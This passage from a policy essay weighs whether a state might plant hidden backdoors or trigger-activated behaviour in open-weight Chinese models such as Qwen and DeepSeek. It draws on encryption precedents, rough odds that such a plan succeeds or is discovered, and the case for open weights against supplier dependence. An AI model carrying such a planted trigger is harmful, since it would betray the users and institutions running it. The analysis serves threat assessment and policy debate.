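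Dual_EC resembles the undetectable backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, because only the holder of a secret could use it. Even so, it may have helped someone else. The American company Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls, and in 2012 an intruder changed a constant in Juniper's code, apparently to read customers' traffic. Juniper did not announce that it had found the change until December 2015.

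A trigger in public weights would carry a similar risk, since an outsider who discovered it could use it against anyone still running the model, including people in China. Chinese companies build on Qwen and DeepSeek too, and CNAS cites research on the use of DeepSeek by China's military and public security agencies.

The precedents also had an advantage that an open model lacks. The agencies behind Crypto AG knew which governments had bought its machines, and that they would use them for secrets. Alibaba does not know who is running Qwen privately, for what purpose, or which of its more than 460 published models they chose. Suppose a particular target has a one-in-five chance of using the right family of models and a one-in-four chance of having an affected version. Suppose the behaviour then has an even chance of surviving the target's changes, a one-in-five chance of meeting its trigger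 at a useful moment, and an even chance of getting past other safeguards. The chance that the whole plan works is

1/5 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/400.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but a plan that depends on several uncertain steps would be unreliable against any one target. Against a thousand similar targets, it would work two or three times on average. A backdoor in an open model would therefore make more sense for a state that wanted to cause scattered disruption than for one that wanted a particular ministry's secrets.

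Publishing a model's weights also preserves evidence of any backdoor. A hosted service could misbehave towards one customer for an hour and leave little to examine, but published files stay on many people's disks, where investigators can test them years later with better tools. If investigators had a 5% chance of finding a backdoor each year, their chance of finding it within 20 years would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Few people would be running the model by then, but the discovery could still harm its maker if the company were in business.

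Discovery of a planted behaviour would probably hurt a Chinese developer more than it hurt the owners of Crypto AG, the intelligence agencies that had bought the company to rig its products. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business, in which it invests roughly $17 billion a year, and DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $74 billion in August. Customers would presumably start to distrust other Chinese developers as well. China's government would lose some of the prestige and influence that *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists among the reasons for releasing open models.

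These consequences may deter less than they appear to. If the behaviour looked like an ordinary flaw, the company could deny planting it deliberately. Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage, yet Congress paid to remove Huawei equipment. A Chinese developer that expects its models to be removed without confirmed wrongdoing has less to gain from keeping them free of hidden behaviours.

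A government preparing for war might also care little about lost exports. In February 2024 American security agencies said Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of US energy, water and transport organisations so they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. If the agencies are right, the Chinese government is willing to risk exposure to gain wartime access. But hackers can choose their targets and confirm that they have got in, which the developer of an open model usually cannot do.

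In peacetime, a backdoor in a flagship open model seems a poor choice for a state that can also hack its targets or make demands of a hosted service. It becomes a better choice if the state expects a conflict soon and would settle for unpredictable damage. Political slant is different because China's content rules already require it at home, and years of publicity about it have not stopped Chinese models from spreading.

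### Open weights as protection against dependence

Many governments want open models because they fear depending on a foreign supplier. Hugging Face argues that a public institution can adapt such a model to local data under its own country's laws, and run it on domestic hardware instead of a foreign cloud. The institution would still have its copy if it faced sanctions or a dispute with the developer's government.

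The clearest recent use of a chokepoint in AI was by the United States. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to disable both worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). The suspension was brief, but customers had no copy of either model to use in the meantime. Days later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download.

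Farrell and Newman's two effects are much stronger for closed American models than for open Chinese ones. The American companies can see their customers' prompts and end their access, and the US government has authority over these companies and has used it before. Rohozinski observes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Washington is also in a contest with its allies over access to AI. A European ministry that mainly feared being cut off could reasonably prefer a downloaded Qwen to an American service. Its main worry about Qwen might be a hidden behaviour, but the American service could have one too.

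American open models also come with conditions. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and its terms for some models that process images exclude companies based in the European Union. American agencies took part in both encryption precedents, so a foreign government has at least as much historical reason to suspect planted behaviour in an American model.

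Keeping a copy does not make users fully independent. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that when developers withhold their data and code, their choices become everyone else's defaults. A ministry can fine-tune its copy of Qwen indefinitely, but it probably cannot afford to train a successor from scratch. It can keep a second model from another country tested and ready to run, which adds a yearly cost but makes it much cheaper to switch away from Qwen.
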